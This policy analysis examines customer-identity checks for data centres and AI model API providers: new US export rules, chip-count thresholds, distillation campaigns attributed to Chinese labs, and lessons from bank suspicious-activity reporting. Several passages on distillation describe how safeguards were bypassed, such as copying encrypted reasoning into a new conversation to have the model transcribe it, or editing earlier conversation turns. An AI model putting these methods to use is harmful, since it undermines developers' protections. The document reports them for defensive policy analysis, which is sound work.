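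Data centres that were already providing this much computing to companies from listed countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so they could find it hard to buy their next generation of chips. According to Huxiu, violations of the export regulations carry civil penalties of up to $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, and criminal penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

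The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS does not consider them the same security threat. An operator who relies on the exception has to find out what the customer is using the chips for. A customer doing other work has a reason to describe it as recommendation, and checking that description would require the kind of workload classification that Heim and colleagues doubted would be accurate in a commercial data centre.

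The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to other countries. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller of the chips meets certain reporting requirements. These requirements apply to the sale of chips, and BIS mentions no duty to report a customer's training run in its summary of the rule. Section 7.308 of the 2024 proposal was meant to require such reports.

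### Twelve million TPP in chips

The threshold is easier to judge as a number of chips. In simplified form,

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used.

An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800. The H200 has more memory but the same processing speed, so it is also below the January ceiling of 21,000. A total TPP of 12,000,000 is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which each have a TPP of about 36,000.

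With the same assumptions as in the earlier calculations (a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, 40 percent of that rate in actual use, and 90 days), 760 H100s perform

760 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is about 1/42 of the 2023 executive order's interim reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of this size would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶, and a little over a year to reach the European Union's 10²⁵. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed more. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), each recipient could have bought up to 26,900,000 TPP a year as a low amount of computing. That is about 1,700 H100s.

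The comparison with 10²⁶ is imprecise because TPP measures capacity, while the 2023 level counted operations performed. A customer exceeds the November threshold by renting 1,000 H100s for one afternoon, but not by renting 700 for five years. TPP also multiplies operations per second by bit length, so an H100 has the same TPP for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit numbers, even though it performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second. A laboratory that trained entirely in 8-bit numbers could get nearly 5 × 10²⁴ operations out of the same 760 chips in 90 days.

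A low capacity threshold makes it much harder to hide a large run by splitting it. In the earlier example of 32,000 chips split among three companies, each company's share is about fourteen times the November threshold, and renting all 32,000 from each company in turn would exceed it by even more. To stay below the threshold and still perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, the customer would need more than forty separate data centres. If it connected them to train one model, they might count as linked.

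### The case for the rule and the objections

The main argument for the rule is that controlling only chip sales achieves little if a laboratory can easily rent the same chips and train the same model. BIS calls the new requirement a "logical extension" of the existing ones, and lists weapons development, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation among the possible uses of the models. In the Select Committee on the CCP's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said that China had exploited such loopholes for years.

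Formal comments from industry are not due until January 2027, so the objections so far come mainly from lawyers and people in the region. Morrison Foerster disputes what BIS says about both past and future conduct, and writes that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that already served Chinese customers remotely. That dispute matters to operators who relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014. They also have to decide whether to apply for a licence only four weeks after the comment period closes, possibly before BIS has answered questions about how to count.

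The economic objection is that data centres will lose customers because of the rule. *US Takes Aim at South-East Asian Data Centres* (Park, 2026), another Korean report, cites Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, who expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing in the region's existing and planned data centres, with Malaysia probably hit hardest. Huxiu expects banks to reassess loans to data centres whose tenants include ByteDance and Tencent, and to add protective clauses. If they do, lenders will also want to know who a data centre's customers are.

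BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside the agency. The rule's authorship may make foreign governments more inclined to see the customer checks as part of American policy towards China, though it has little bearing on whether the threshold is sensible.

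### Customer checks aimed at future treaty parties

For a treaty body, the most useful change is that data centres outside the United States must find out which country a large customer is owned or controlled from. The duty depends on the chips a company uses, so it covers the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, which the 2024 proposal left out, and even a Malaysian company with no American owners. Checking whether any person in a listed country owns or controls a customer is also more likely to reveal a ministry's involvement than the proposal's search for individual owners.

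Chips in the United States appear to fall outside the new control because nobody exports them. The identity checks proposed in 2024 would apply to a Chinese laboratory renting a cluster in Virginia, but they are not in force.

An operator must ask all its large customers about their ownership to identify those from listed countries. It will therefore probably hold some records on American and European customers too, at least enough to show that they are not Chinese. A treaty could use this, because recording every customer's ultimate parent would take little extra work.

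The larger difficulty is that a customer who answers truthfully may be refused. The rule is meant to restrict companies from China, Russia and other listed countries, but an agreement on advanced AI would be of little use without China. Suppose a Chinese laboratory wants to use 5,000 H100s in Johor. If it discloses its parent company, the operator must apply for a licence from American officials, who would then learn about the project and could refuse. The laboratory therefore has good reason to use an intermediary with a different owner, or to rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. The operator may also turn the laboratory away to avoid the paperwork. The laboratory might then train on chips in China, where no foreign company keeps a record.

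Under an agreement that limited training without banning foreign rental, the same laboratory could disclose its parent and keep renting its chips, provided that its government had declared the training run. The checks could be almost identical to those used for export controls. But companies from every party to the agreement, including the United States, would have to answer the same questions, and the information would have to go somewhere other than an American licensing office.

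The host country's government is one possibility. On 12 November, a week before the American rule took effect, Malaysia said it was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to Park. Huxiu reports that the law might require disclosure of who operates each data centre and how many AI chips it imports. One aim is to prevent chips from being re-exported, but a Malaysian authority could also use those figures in its own declaration. The authority would still need the customers' names, which the American rule now requires operators to find out.

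## Identity checks and misuse reports at model API providers

A laboratory that copies a model by distillation needs answers from it, and the 2024 proposal does not clearly cover the companies that sell those answers. Even so, these companies check some of their customers, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on customers who had deceived them.

### The 2024 definition applied to a model API

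The proposal, whose text AGORA reproduces, covers computing resources on which the customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined".

A plain text API does not meet this definition. When the law firm's program sends a contract and receives a list of unusual clauses, all the software running on the provider's machines is the provider's own. The definition's examples of software are operating systems and applications, and a prompt is neither, although one could argue that a long prompt is a kind of program because it contains instructions for the model.

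Fine-tuning is harder to classify. A customer might upload 5,000 past conversations with its clients, and the provider trains the model a little further on them so that it answers in the same style. The proposal defines training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which includes fine-tuning. However, the customer chooses only the data and the provider's software runs the training, so the service is probably not an IaaS product. If it were, an afternoon of fine-tuning a large model might require a report, unless the Commerce Department excluded such cases in its interpretive rules.

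An API that also runs the customer's code probably qualifies. Some providers offer a small virtual computer alongside the model, on which the customer's program can analyse a spreadsheet or test software. The definition says that the customer "typically" controls the operating system, which may not be true here, but "typically" allows exceptions. The provider would then have to identify its foreign customers because of a side feature, while a competitor selling the same model without it would not.

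To cover model APIs deliberately, the Department would have to add access to provider-operated AI models to the definition as a second kind of product. It would also have to rewrite the definition of a reseller, which now includes anyone who offers the product to a third party "in whole or in part". Read literally, that would include an Indonesian company whose homework app sends pupils' questions to an American model, and the company would need a written programme for identifying every pupil who uses the app. The new text would have to distinguish companies that sell their own product from those that mainly pass on access to the model.

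The size of a training run would no longer work as the trigger for a report. As a rule of thumb, a model's work in reading and writing text is

operations ≈ 2 × parameters used per token × number of tokens.

If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure came to 2,000 tokens, and the model used 100 billion parameters for each token, the total would be 2 × 10¹¹ × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ = 6.4 × 10²¹ operations, about 1/16,000 of the 10²⁶ threshold in the 2023 executive order. Both assumptions are guesses, but even if each were ten times too low, the total would be less than a hundredth of the threshold.

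A customer who distills a model buys its answers through the API and later uses them to train another model, on machines the API company does not run. Section 7.308 also covers transactions that could lead to such training, so an official might apply it to the sale of those answers. The API company would then have to judge the size of a model it will probably never see. In most cases, a company that knew enough to file the report would already have closed the account.

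### What providers ask their customers

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. To apply this rule fully, it would need to know who owns each customer, but the checks it has described are narrower. Anthropic (2026) says in its September threat report that it can require proof of identity when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from China, Russia or Iran, and that it bans accounts that fail to provide it. After the February campaigns, it also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it found were the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

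Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to ask users of its Free, Pro and Max plans for a government identity document and biometric data. Techzine notes that the policy does not apply to business subscriptions or specify what would prompt a request. According to Didit, which itself sells identity checks, the images go to a contractor, Persona, which holds them on Anthropic's behalf. A national authority that wanted to inspect the original documents might therefore have to approach Persona. Users can try again if their photograph is blurry. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* notes that Anthropic may still ban a user who passes, for example for creating the account in an unsupported country.

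In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to pass an identity check before using some of its newest models through the API. Someone at the organisation had to present a government identity document, and one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit makes it harder to open hundreds of accounts, since each needs a different person's document.

Such a check establishes that someone passed it on a certain day with a document that appeared valid. The person may be acting for somebody else, or the document may be false or stolen. Even if the customer is honest, someone else may be sending the requests. Software identifies its account to an API with a key, a string of characters that works much like a password, and criminals steal and resell these keys. In *LLMjacking*, David (2026) cites Google's finding that some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent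 charges in a day. Google also believes that a service selling unlimited access for about $60 a month runs on stolen keys. A provider that reported the verified holder of a stolen key would be reporting the victim of the theft.

Companies choose customers more carefully for their most sensitive models. DW reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 but kept Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, mostly for vetted organisations. OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers, at the US government's request. When a model has only a few dozen customers, the provider can examine each one's owners and intended use.

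### The order to exclude foreign nationals

A US export control directive in June 2026 tested how much a provider knows about the people using its models. Anthropic received it on 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive required the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

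The short notice may explain part of this, but an API company would struggle to sort users by nationality even with months to prepare. For example, a manufacturer in Ohio may have built Claude into an internal tool used by two hundred engineers, some of them Indian or German citizens, while Anthropic sees only requests from one account with an American owner. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected companies, advises customers to work out which of their users are foreign nationals and which internal systems call the models.

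The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. It remained unclear what, if anything, Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A treaty rule would work better if it required providers to identify who owns each customer, which they can at least investigate, rather than the citizenship of every user.

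### How long the text lasts

OpenAI retains text for 30 days but exempts some customers. Anthropic made 30-day retention compulsory for Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and it acknowledged that the change carried "real costs" with customers. A provider can therefore make retention a condition of access to its strongest model, and a treaty could require providers to do so.

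A thirty-day retention period is short for an international inquiry. If a treaty body asked in September about requests sent in June, the provider might no longer have the text, unless it had already saved the suspicious conversations.

The text can also concern people who have never dealt with the provider. According to Anthropic's September report, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi recorded users' conversations with its MiMo models and replayed them through Claude to generate training data. The requests contained names, contact details and corporate information from hundreds of Xiaomi users. An inspector who read those records to investigate Xiaomi would also see its customers' private information.

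### The published campaigns

In its February 2026 disclosure, Anthropic accused three laboratories, attributing more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges in a little over six weeks, as Euronext reported. By September it was attributing over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two Alibaba figures should not be added together because their periods overlap.

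On 30 September, OpenAI described a campaign against its own models. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI encrypts that record because a competitor could train on it. The campaign's operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to transcribe it in plain text. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports a peak of 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it stopped the campaign.

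The last column of the table divides the exchanges by the accounts.

| Attributed to | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 270, or 13 a day |
| Alibaba | 22 April–5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150, or 26 a day |
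| Alibaba, busiest day | Between May and July 2026 | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 in one day |
| Moonshot, for a "core cluster" | 24–25 July 2026 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4, or 2 a day |

A programmer who uses Claude at work could easily send 26 requests a day, and a shop's customer service program could send thousands. A rule requiring a report on every account with more than 10,000 exchanges a month would cover the shop but not the average account in most of these campaigns.

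Some accounts were larger than the averages suggest. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, or between 3,400 and 34,000 each. On Alibaba's busiest day, the average account sent a request every 100 seconds around the clock, which an ordinary business application might do but no individual would. Volume is therefore worth watching, especially on accounts sold to individuals. The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends comparing an account's usage with its subscription and looking for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum. But a distiller can stay under any fixed limit by opening more accounts.

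All the figures come from companies accusing their competitors, and the evidence they offer varies. Anthropic describes the kinds of evidence it used without publishing the data. OpenAI attributed its core cluster to people working on behalf of Moonshot but gave no technical grounds, and told CyberScoop it was withholding further information "for security reasons". The agencies' advisory also names Moonshot and lists the models it allegedly copied. A treaty body could hardly put such an accusation to China without evidence that Chinese experts could examine.

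### Linking the accounts

An investigator can group 24,000 small accounts into a few large customers by looking for things the accounts have in common. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. If accounts A and B were paid for with the same card, and B and C connected from the same server, all three may belong to the same customer, even though A and C share nothing directly. Repeating this across the whole customer base can reveal a network of thousands of accounts.

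A single shared detail can wrongly link unrelated accounts. Two thousand students may share a university's internet address, for example, so an investigator who treated the address as proof would put them all in the same network. Several independent links are much more reliable evidence, especially if the prompts are also similar. Anthropic gives the example of a harmless-looking request for expert data analysis, variations of which arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

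After finding a network of accounts, a provider must still identify who runs it. Anthropic used request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request, to trace the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and to match the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It compared MiniMax's activity with the laboratory's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This evidence gives good grounds for suspicion, though a careful operator could avoid leaving most of it.

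Resellers make attribution harder. One proxy service, which sold access to people who could not get it directly, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' requests, so a single account might have carried both. According to Anthropic's September report, MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. A search for the beneficial owner could in principle have found MiniMax, which is the strongest case for including that part of the 2024 proposal in an API rule.

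Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, got some of its data by buying transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' applications and routing services. The users may have had ordinary reasons for every question, and SenseTime would not appear in Anthropic's records as the customer for those exchanges, so even a perfect identity check on every account would not reveal that SenseTime had acquired the data.

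### Proposals for checks and for sharing

The 2026 documents on distillation recommend more cooperation, but not a general duty to identify API customers or report them to a government. The joint advisory recommends that companies compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators, but no rule requires them to. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, defined adversarial distillation and its methods in a February 2026 issue brief but made no recommendation on verifying accounts, according to *The Hydra Account Problem* by Didit, which would profit from such a recommendation.

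Anthropic has asked the US government for more help, but Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that existing export controls do not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation. Earlier that month, the directive on Fable 5 had shown that the government was prepared to use export powers to restrict access to a particular model, which Greenberg Traurig calls the first known case. The government could perhaps use the same powers to require ownership checks on API customers without changing the definition of an IaaS product, though a licensing office would again see the results first.

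Companies already share some information voluntarily. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud providers and "relevant authorities", and part of its evidence against the three laboratories came from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. OpenAI shared with the Frontier Model Forum what it learned from its July campaign, because other companies' models had the same weakness. A technical indicator might be a server address or a recurring pattern in prompts, and it lets another company search its own records without receiving a list of customers.

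The 2024 proposal would have made some of this easier for cloud companies, because its limits on disclosing identity records did not have to apply when a provider shared "threat information" with other American providers or with relevant consortia. An API rule could copy this exception, but it would have to specify whether distillation counts as a threat. It would also need to include foreign companies, since a treaty body would learn nothing from an exchange among American providers about a campaign that also used a French model.

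Companies have a financial reason not to check their customers too closely, because distillers pay for their requests. Anthropic gave up "meaningful" revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic, according to Xu in *Anthropic Announces Progress Against Distillation* (2026), a Chinese news report. Customers who meet resistance at one company can also try another. Anthropic saw employees of the Chinese laboratory Zhipu give up on extracting Fable's cybersecurity skills and switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A legal duty on all providers would reduce the advantage of the least careful one.

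Companies can also make distillation less worthwhile without identifying anybody. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic calls the evidence early, and it can presumably measure the reduction only in campaigns it has detected. The methods include hiding more of the model's reasoning and blocking suspicious requests. Xu reports that Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began. If the estimate holds, a treaty that requires such defences might reduce distillation more than one that requires companies to collect customers' names.

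### Objections to checking every customer

The obvious objection to identity checks is their cost. In 2024, the Commerce Department estimated that checking each new cloud account would take $39 of a manager's time. A hobbyist who spends $5 a month on requests would take eight months to bring in that much revenue. An automated check of a passport photograph should cost far less, but it still excludes people who lack the right document or do not want to provide a face scan.

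Exempting small customers would avoid most of the cost of identity checks for cloud rental, but it would defeat the purpose of checks for model APIs, because large distillation campaigns consist of small accounts. Regulators would have to either require checks on every customer or let providers start with an email address and a payment card, then demand documents once an account looks linked to others. Anthropic's present system is closer to the second option, which is cheaper and less intrusive but depends on the provider noticing the link.

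Some people have good reasons to stay anonymous. A journalist might ask a model to explain leaked documents, or an employee might ask how to report a crime by her manager. If the provider holds a copy of the user's passport and the text of her questions, a court order or security breach could expose both. An API rule could reduce this risk by requiring providers to keep identity documents with a separate contractor, as Anthropic does, and to delete text quickly. However, quick deletion would also remove the best evidence of distillation.

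Defences against distillers also burden honest developers. Xu reports that some have had to update their software because new API accounts can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation with certain Claude models, a technique that attackers used to extract reasoning. Anthropic puts the share of false positives in its classifier below 0.1 percent, but since September it has charged for requests that the classifier blocks, so an honest developer may pay without getting an answer. The joint advisory suggests subtly altering responses to suspected distillers, which would give wrongly suspected customers worse answers without their knowing there was anything to appeal.

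Account checks do not cover open-weight models, because anyone with suitable chips can download the published weights and query the model without an account. The three agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling models including GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published. Axios reported in June 2026 that Chinese companies were releasing open-weight models to rival Claude Opus 4.8, then one of Anthropic's best. Checks on API customers can therefore protect only whatever lead closed models still have over open ones.

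### What a provider could certify

A treaty could call for API companies to sign statements about their customers, with penalties for false ones. The companies would then need to separate what they can prove with their records from what their investigators believe.

| Subject | Could certify | Could only suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | A named person or company passed a stated check on a stated date | That the customer was acting for someone else |
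| Sender | Which account's key came with each request | Who sent the request |
| Quantity | Tokens in and out, by model and by month | How much went to a reseller's separate clients |
| Links | That 400 accounts used the same 12 payment cards | That one organisation controlled all 400 |
| Purpose | That requests matched a described pattern, if it kept the text | That somebody trained a model on the answers |
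| State | The country of registration and the owners the customer declared | That a government knew of the work or directed it |

The statement about links between accounts would be the most useful for detecting distillation, and a provider could make it without accusing anyone. For example, it could certify that 1,500 accounts with the same payment details sent 400,000 requests in 20 days, and state separately that it believes Xiaomi was responsible. China could then dispute Xiaomi's responsibility without denying the count.

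A provider could not truthfully certify that no laboratory in a particular country had used its model. SenseTime's purchases went through people who may have been genuine customers, and MiniMax's shell company concealed its parent. The provider could at most certify that it had applied certain checks to certain accounts and found no such laboratory among them.

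## Suspicious activity reports from banks

American banks have reported on their customers to the government for more than fifty years. Their experience is the best record of what happens when thousands of firms send reports to a single office, in this case the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The 2024 proposal for cloud companies also borrowed its identity checks from banking law. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), about 335,000 financial institutions and other filers send it reports. That year it received 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions and 4.8 million of suspicious activity.

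### From opening an account to filing a report

When a customer opens an account, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its amendments require the bank to verify who the customer is and, for a company, who its beneficial owners are. The bank must also assess the risk that the customer will launder money or finance terrorism, look more closely at risky customers, and monitor the account while it is open. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) uses these duties as the starting point for a similar scheme for rented computing.

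A bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one day. The bank must add up the customer's cash transactions for the day across all its branches. The amount alone triggers this threshold report, so the bank files one when a restaurant owner deposits $12,000 after a busy weekend, even if it has known her for twenty years. The form has 57 fields, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

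Someone with $27,000 in cash can still avoid a CTR by depositing $9,000 on each of three days. This is called structuring, and it is itself a crime. Banks and other institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of it each year from 2019 to 2023. Police officers told GAO that the threshold helps them partly by pushing criminals into structuring, which banks can spot. An AI agreement could likewise prohibit splitting a training run to avoid a report, though someone would have to prove intent.

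Banks report structuring in a suspicious activity report (SAR), which Congress authorised in 1992. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual for American bank examiners, sets out when a bank must file one, usually for a transaction or series of transactions totalling at least $5,000 that the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" involves illegal activity, is meant to evade the reporting rules, or has no apparent lawful purpose. Suppose a florist who normally takes in $8,000 a month receives $90,000 from companies in five countries. If the bank can find no reasonable explanation, it has 30 days to file a report describing the payments and why they seem odd, or 60 days if it cannot identify a suspect. It does not have to prove a crime. It must keep the report and supporting documents for five years and give the documents to investigators on request,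 even without a court order.

The law protects a bank and its staff from civil lawsuits over a suspicious activity report. An API company that reported a foreign laboratory would want similar protection, but an American statute could not stop the laboratory from suing in its own country's courts.

The bank also may not tell the florist about the report, or even confirm to a private litigant that one exists, because a warned suspect could move the money. But this means the florist cannot explain that she has started supplying a hotel chain. This secrecy would be hard to maintain under a treaty, because the treaty body resolves discrepancies by asking the state concerned to explain them. A provider might have to keep silent during a preliminary inquiry, but the state would eventually need to know what it was being asked to explain.

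Keeping SARs secret also depends on everyone who has access to them. In 2020, journalists published details of large banks' SARs after a leak of FinCEN data, according to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*. By 2025, 464 American agencies could search FinCEN's database.

### How many reports anyone opens

Using FinCEN's records, GAO found that law enforcement agencies had opened 5.4 percent of the 167 million currency transaction reports (CTRs) filed from 2014 to 2023 through FinCEN's online portal. Some agencies download the reports to their own systems, so GAO also combined the portal's records with theirs for 2023. It found that the agencies had opened fewer than 3 percent of the ten years' reports in that year.

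Counting opened reports is an imperfect way to measure their use. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none, or read the main details on the search page without opening a report. GAO also left out intelligence agencies. Even so, these errors would have to be very large to change the conclusion that most CTRs go unread.

There is no equivalent count for SARs. *Getting to Effectiveness* comes closest. For it, the Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby group, surveyed 19 of its larger members. In 2017 their systems and staff produced about 16 million alerts, from which they filed some 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of SARs and an average of 0.44 percent of CTRs. The group wants lighter rules, and its follow-up figures exclude cases where the report gave investigators all they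 needed and they never contacted the bank.

Investigators reply that they search the reports later, once they have a suspect. GAO's figures give this some support. Agencies had opened 5.7 percent of currency transaction reports (CTRs) within three years of filing, and 7.6 percent of the 2014 reports by the end of 2023. GAO also surveyed 327 agencies, of which 197 answered, and estimated that 96 percent had used CTRs in the previous three years. According to the IRS (2026), its criminal investigators searched bank reports in 94 percent of their cases in the 2025 fiscal year, and 11.7 percent of their investigations began with such a report.

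These figures and GAO's are compatible because they count different things. Detectives can search the database in nearly every case and never open most of the reports, since most people who deposit cash never become suspects. But the figures do not show how much the reports contributed. For example, a restaurant owner who evades tax will have CTRs in her name just because she runs a restaurant. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that agencies usually do not track whether reports were useful, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which kinds to send more of.

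The disagreement matters most for the $10,000 threshold, which the Treasury set in 1972 and has never adjusted for inflation. In 2023 dollars it would be about $72,880, and GAO calculated that adjusting it would have cut the number of CTRs by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. But in nearly half the investigations that the tax authority opened in 2025, the main suspect had a CTR for less than $20,000, which the higher threshold would have eliminated. GAO's survey suggests that the loss would be tolerable, since an estimated 64 percent of agencies could have worked about as efficiently with SARs in place of CTRs.

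A fixed threshold for computing would become outdated in a similar way, and a treaty body, like the investigators, would not know in advance which reports will matter later. If it expects to consult old records, how long providers keep them matters at least as much as how many reports they send.

### Why banks report too much

Until 1985, regulators hardly enforced the cash-reporting rule, and few banks complied. Egan and Heim describe how a $500,000 penalty for the Bank of Boston that year led to a sharp rise in reports and to more evasion by customers. Penalties are now much larger. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties on three companies, including TD Bank.

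A bank employee who is unsure about the florist is therefore safer filing a report. If the report proves unnecessary, the bank loses some hours of work and the florist cannot sue, whereas failing to file a necessary one may lead to a large fine. This is true even though FFIEC tells examiners not to criticise a bank that followed its procedures and decided against filing, unless the failure was significant or in bad faith.

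Banks may exempt certain well-known business customers from currency transaction reports, but large and regional banks told GAO that they seldom do so because proving that a customer qualifies is more expensive and riskier than filing the report.

Banks' suspicious activity reports (SARs) are often of little use. A lawyer at Adams & Reese who had worked with SARs in the field writes that many described unusual but lawful conduct and left out the details investigators needed. An expert quoted by Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to make banks file more SARs, though not necessarily better ones.

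In 2024 the Bank Policy Institute told FinCEN that banks spent an average of 21.41 hours on each SAR, ten times FinCEN's estimate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*. The institute has an interest in a high figure, but its figure includes time spent reviewing alerts and investigating customers, which FinCEN's estimate left out. The Commerce Department's estimate of 20 minutes for a training report may also leave out such work.

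### False alarms among a million accounts

Even a careful API company would send many mistaken reports if it had to report suspicions about individual accounts. Suppose it has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to people working for a foreign state. If its test for such accounts catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the others, the company would correctly report 80 accounts and mistakenly report about 1,000.

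| | State-linked | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | about 1,000 | about 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 20 | about 998,900 | about 998,920 |
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 7 percent of the flagged accounts are state-linked, because honest customers outnumber state-linked ones by almost 10,000 to one. If the company reported all 1,080 accounts, more than nine in ten reports would be about honest customers. At 21.41 hours each, the banks' figure, investigating them would take about 23,000 hours, or a year's work for eleven or twelve people. For half the flags to be right, the test would have to wrongly flag no more than one honest account in 12,500.

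A second check would help more than a slightly better first one. Suppose the company looks at the 1,080 flagged accounts for payment details that connect them to a known network, and that 80 percent of the state-linked accounts and 1 percent of the others have such details. This leaves 64 state-linked accounts and about 10 others, so 86 percent of the remaining flags are right, but the company has now missed 36 of the 100 state-linked accounts. The calculation also assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently, which might not be true, because an honest customer who uses a suspicious reseller might fail both.

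Cloud customers are easier to screen because few of them rent enough chips to train a large model. If a provider has 50 such customers, five of them state-linked, a test that catches 80 percent of the state-linked customers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would produce about six flags, four of them correct, even though its false-alarm rate is fifty times that of the API company's test. The provider could also investigate all 50 customers individually, as banks do with their riskiest clients.

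### Questions to banks and between countries

FinCEN can also look for a particular person without collecting more reports. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, it sends the names of suspects to banks, which search their records and reply if they find a match. In the 2025 fiscal year, it sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and companies to 13,887 institutions and received 64,259 positive replies. A treaty body could ask national authorities whether any of their cloud companies served a particular laboratory. The companies would not have to disclose their other customers. However, somebody would first have to suspect the laboratory, and thousands of people might learn of the suspicion.

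Section 314(b) lets banks share information with one another about possible money laundering or terrorism. More than 7,200 institutions have registered, but only about 65,000 SARs, 1.4 percent of the total, mentioned such sharing in 2025. Legal permission alone would therefore probably not get cloud companies to compare customers and find a training run split among providers.

Most countries have an office like FinCEN, known as a financial intelligence unit. The units exchange information through the Egmont Group, which had 182 members in FinCEN's latest count. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN received 1,131 requests from foreign units and sent 539. It also received 888 voluntary disclosures from foreign units and made 359. These numbers are small compared with the 26 million reports that American firms filed, because foreign units get answers to specific questions and have no general access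 to the database.

Suppose the Dutch unit asks FinCEN about a company it is investigating in Rotterdam, and FinCEN replies that American banks have filed two SARs on the company's owner. The Dutch unit needs FinCEN's permission before it passes this on to a prosecutor or uses it for a new purpose, under the Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025). The group's *Operational Guidance for FIU Activities and the Exchange of Information* (2024) is not binding, but it states that the principles are binding on members. The international standards against money laundering set a similar rule for bank supervisors, which CFATF's *Recommendation 40* reproduces.

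This control makes governments more willing to share, because they can stop a tax office or a hostile ministry from getting the information second-hand. Under an AI agreement, it could also prevent the treaty body from using what it receives. A government might report that a foreign laboratory had rented 30,000 chips, then refuse to let inspectors mention this to the laboratory's government. The parties would have to consent in advance to certain uses, such as questioning the state concerned. The Egmont Group (2025) already advises units in urgent cases to ask for permission when they first request the information.

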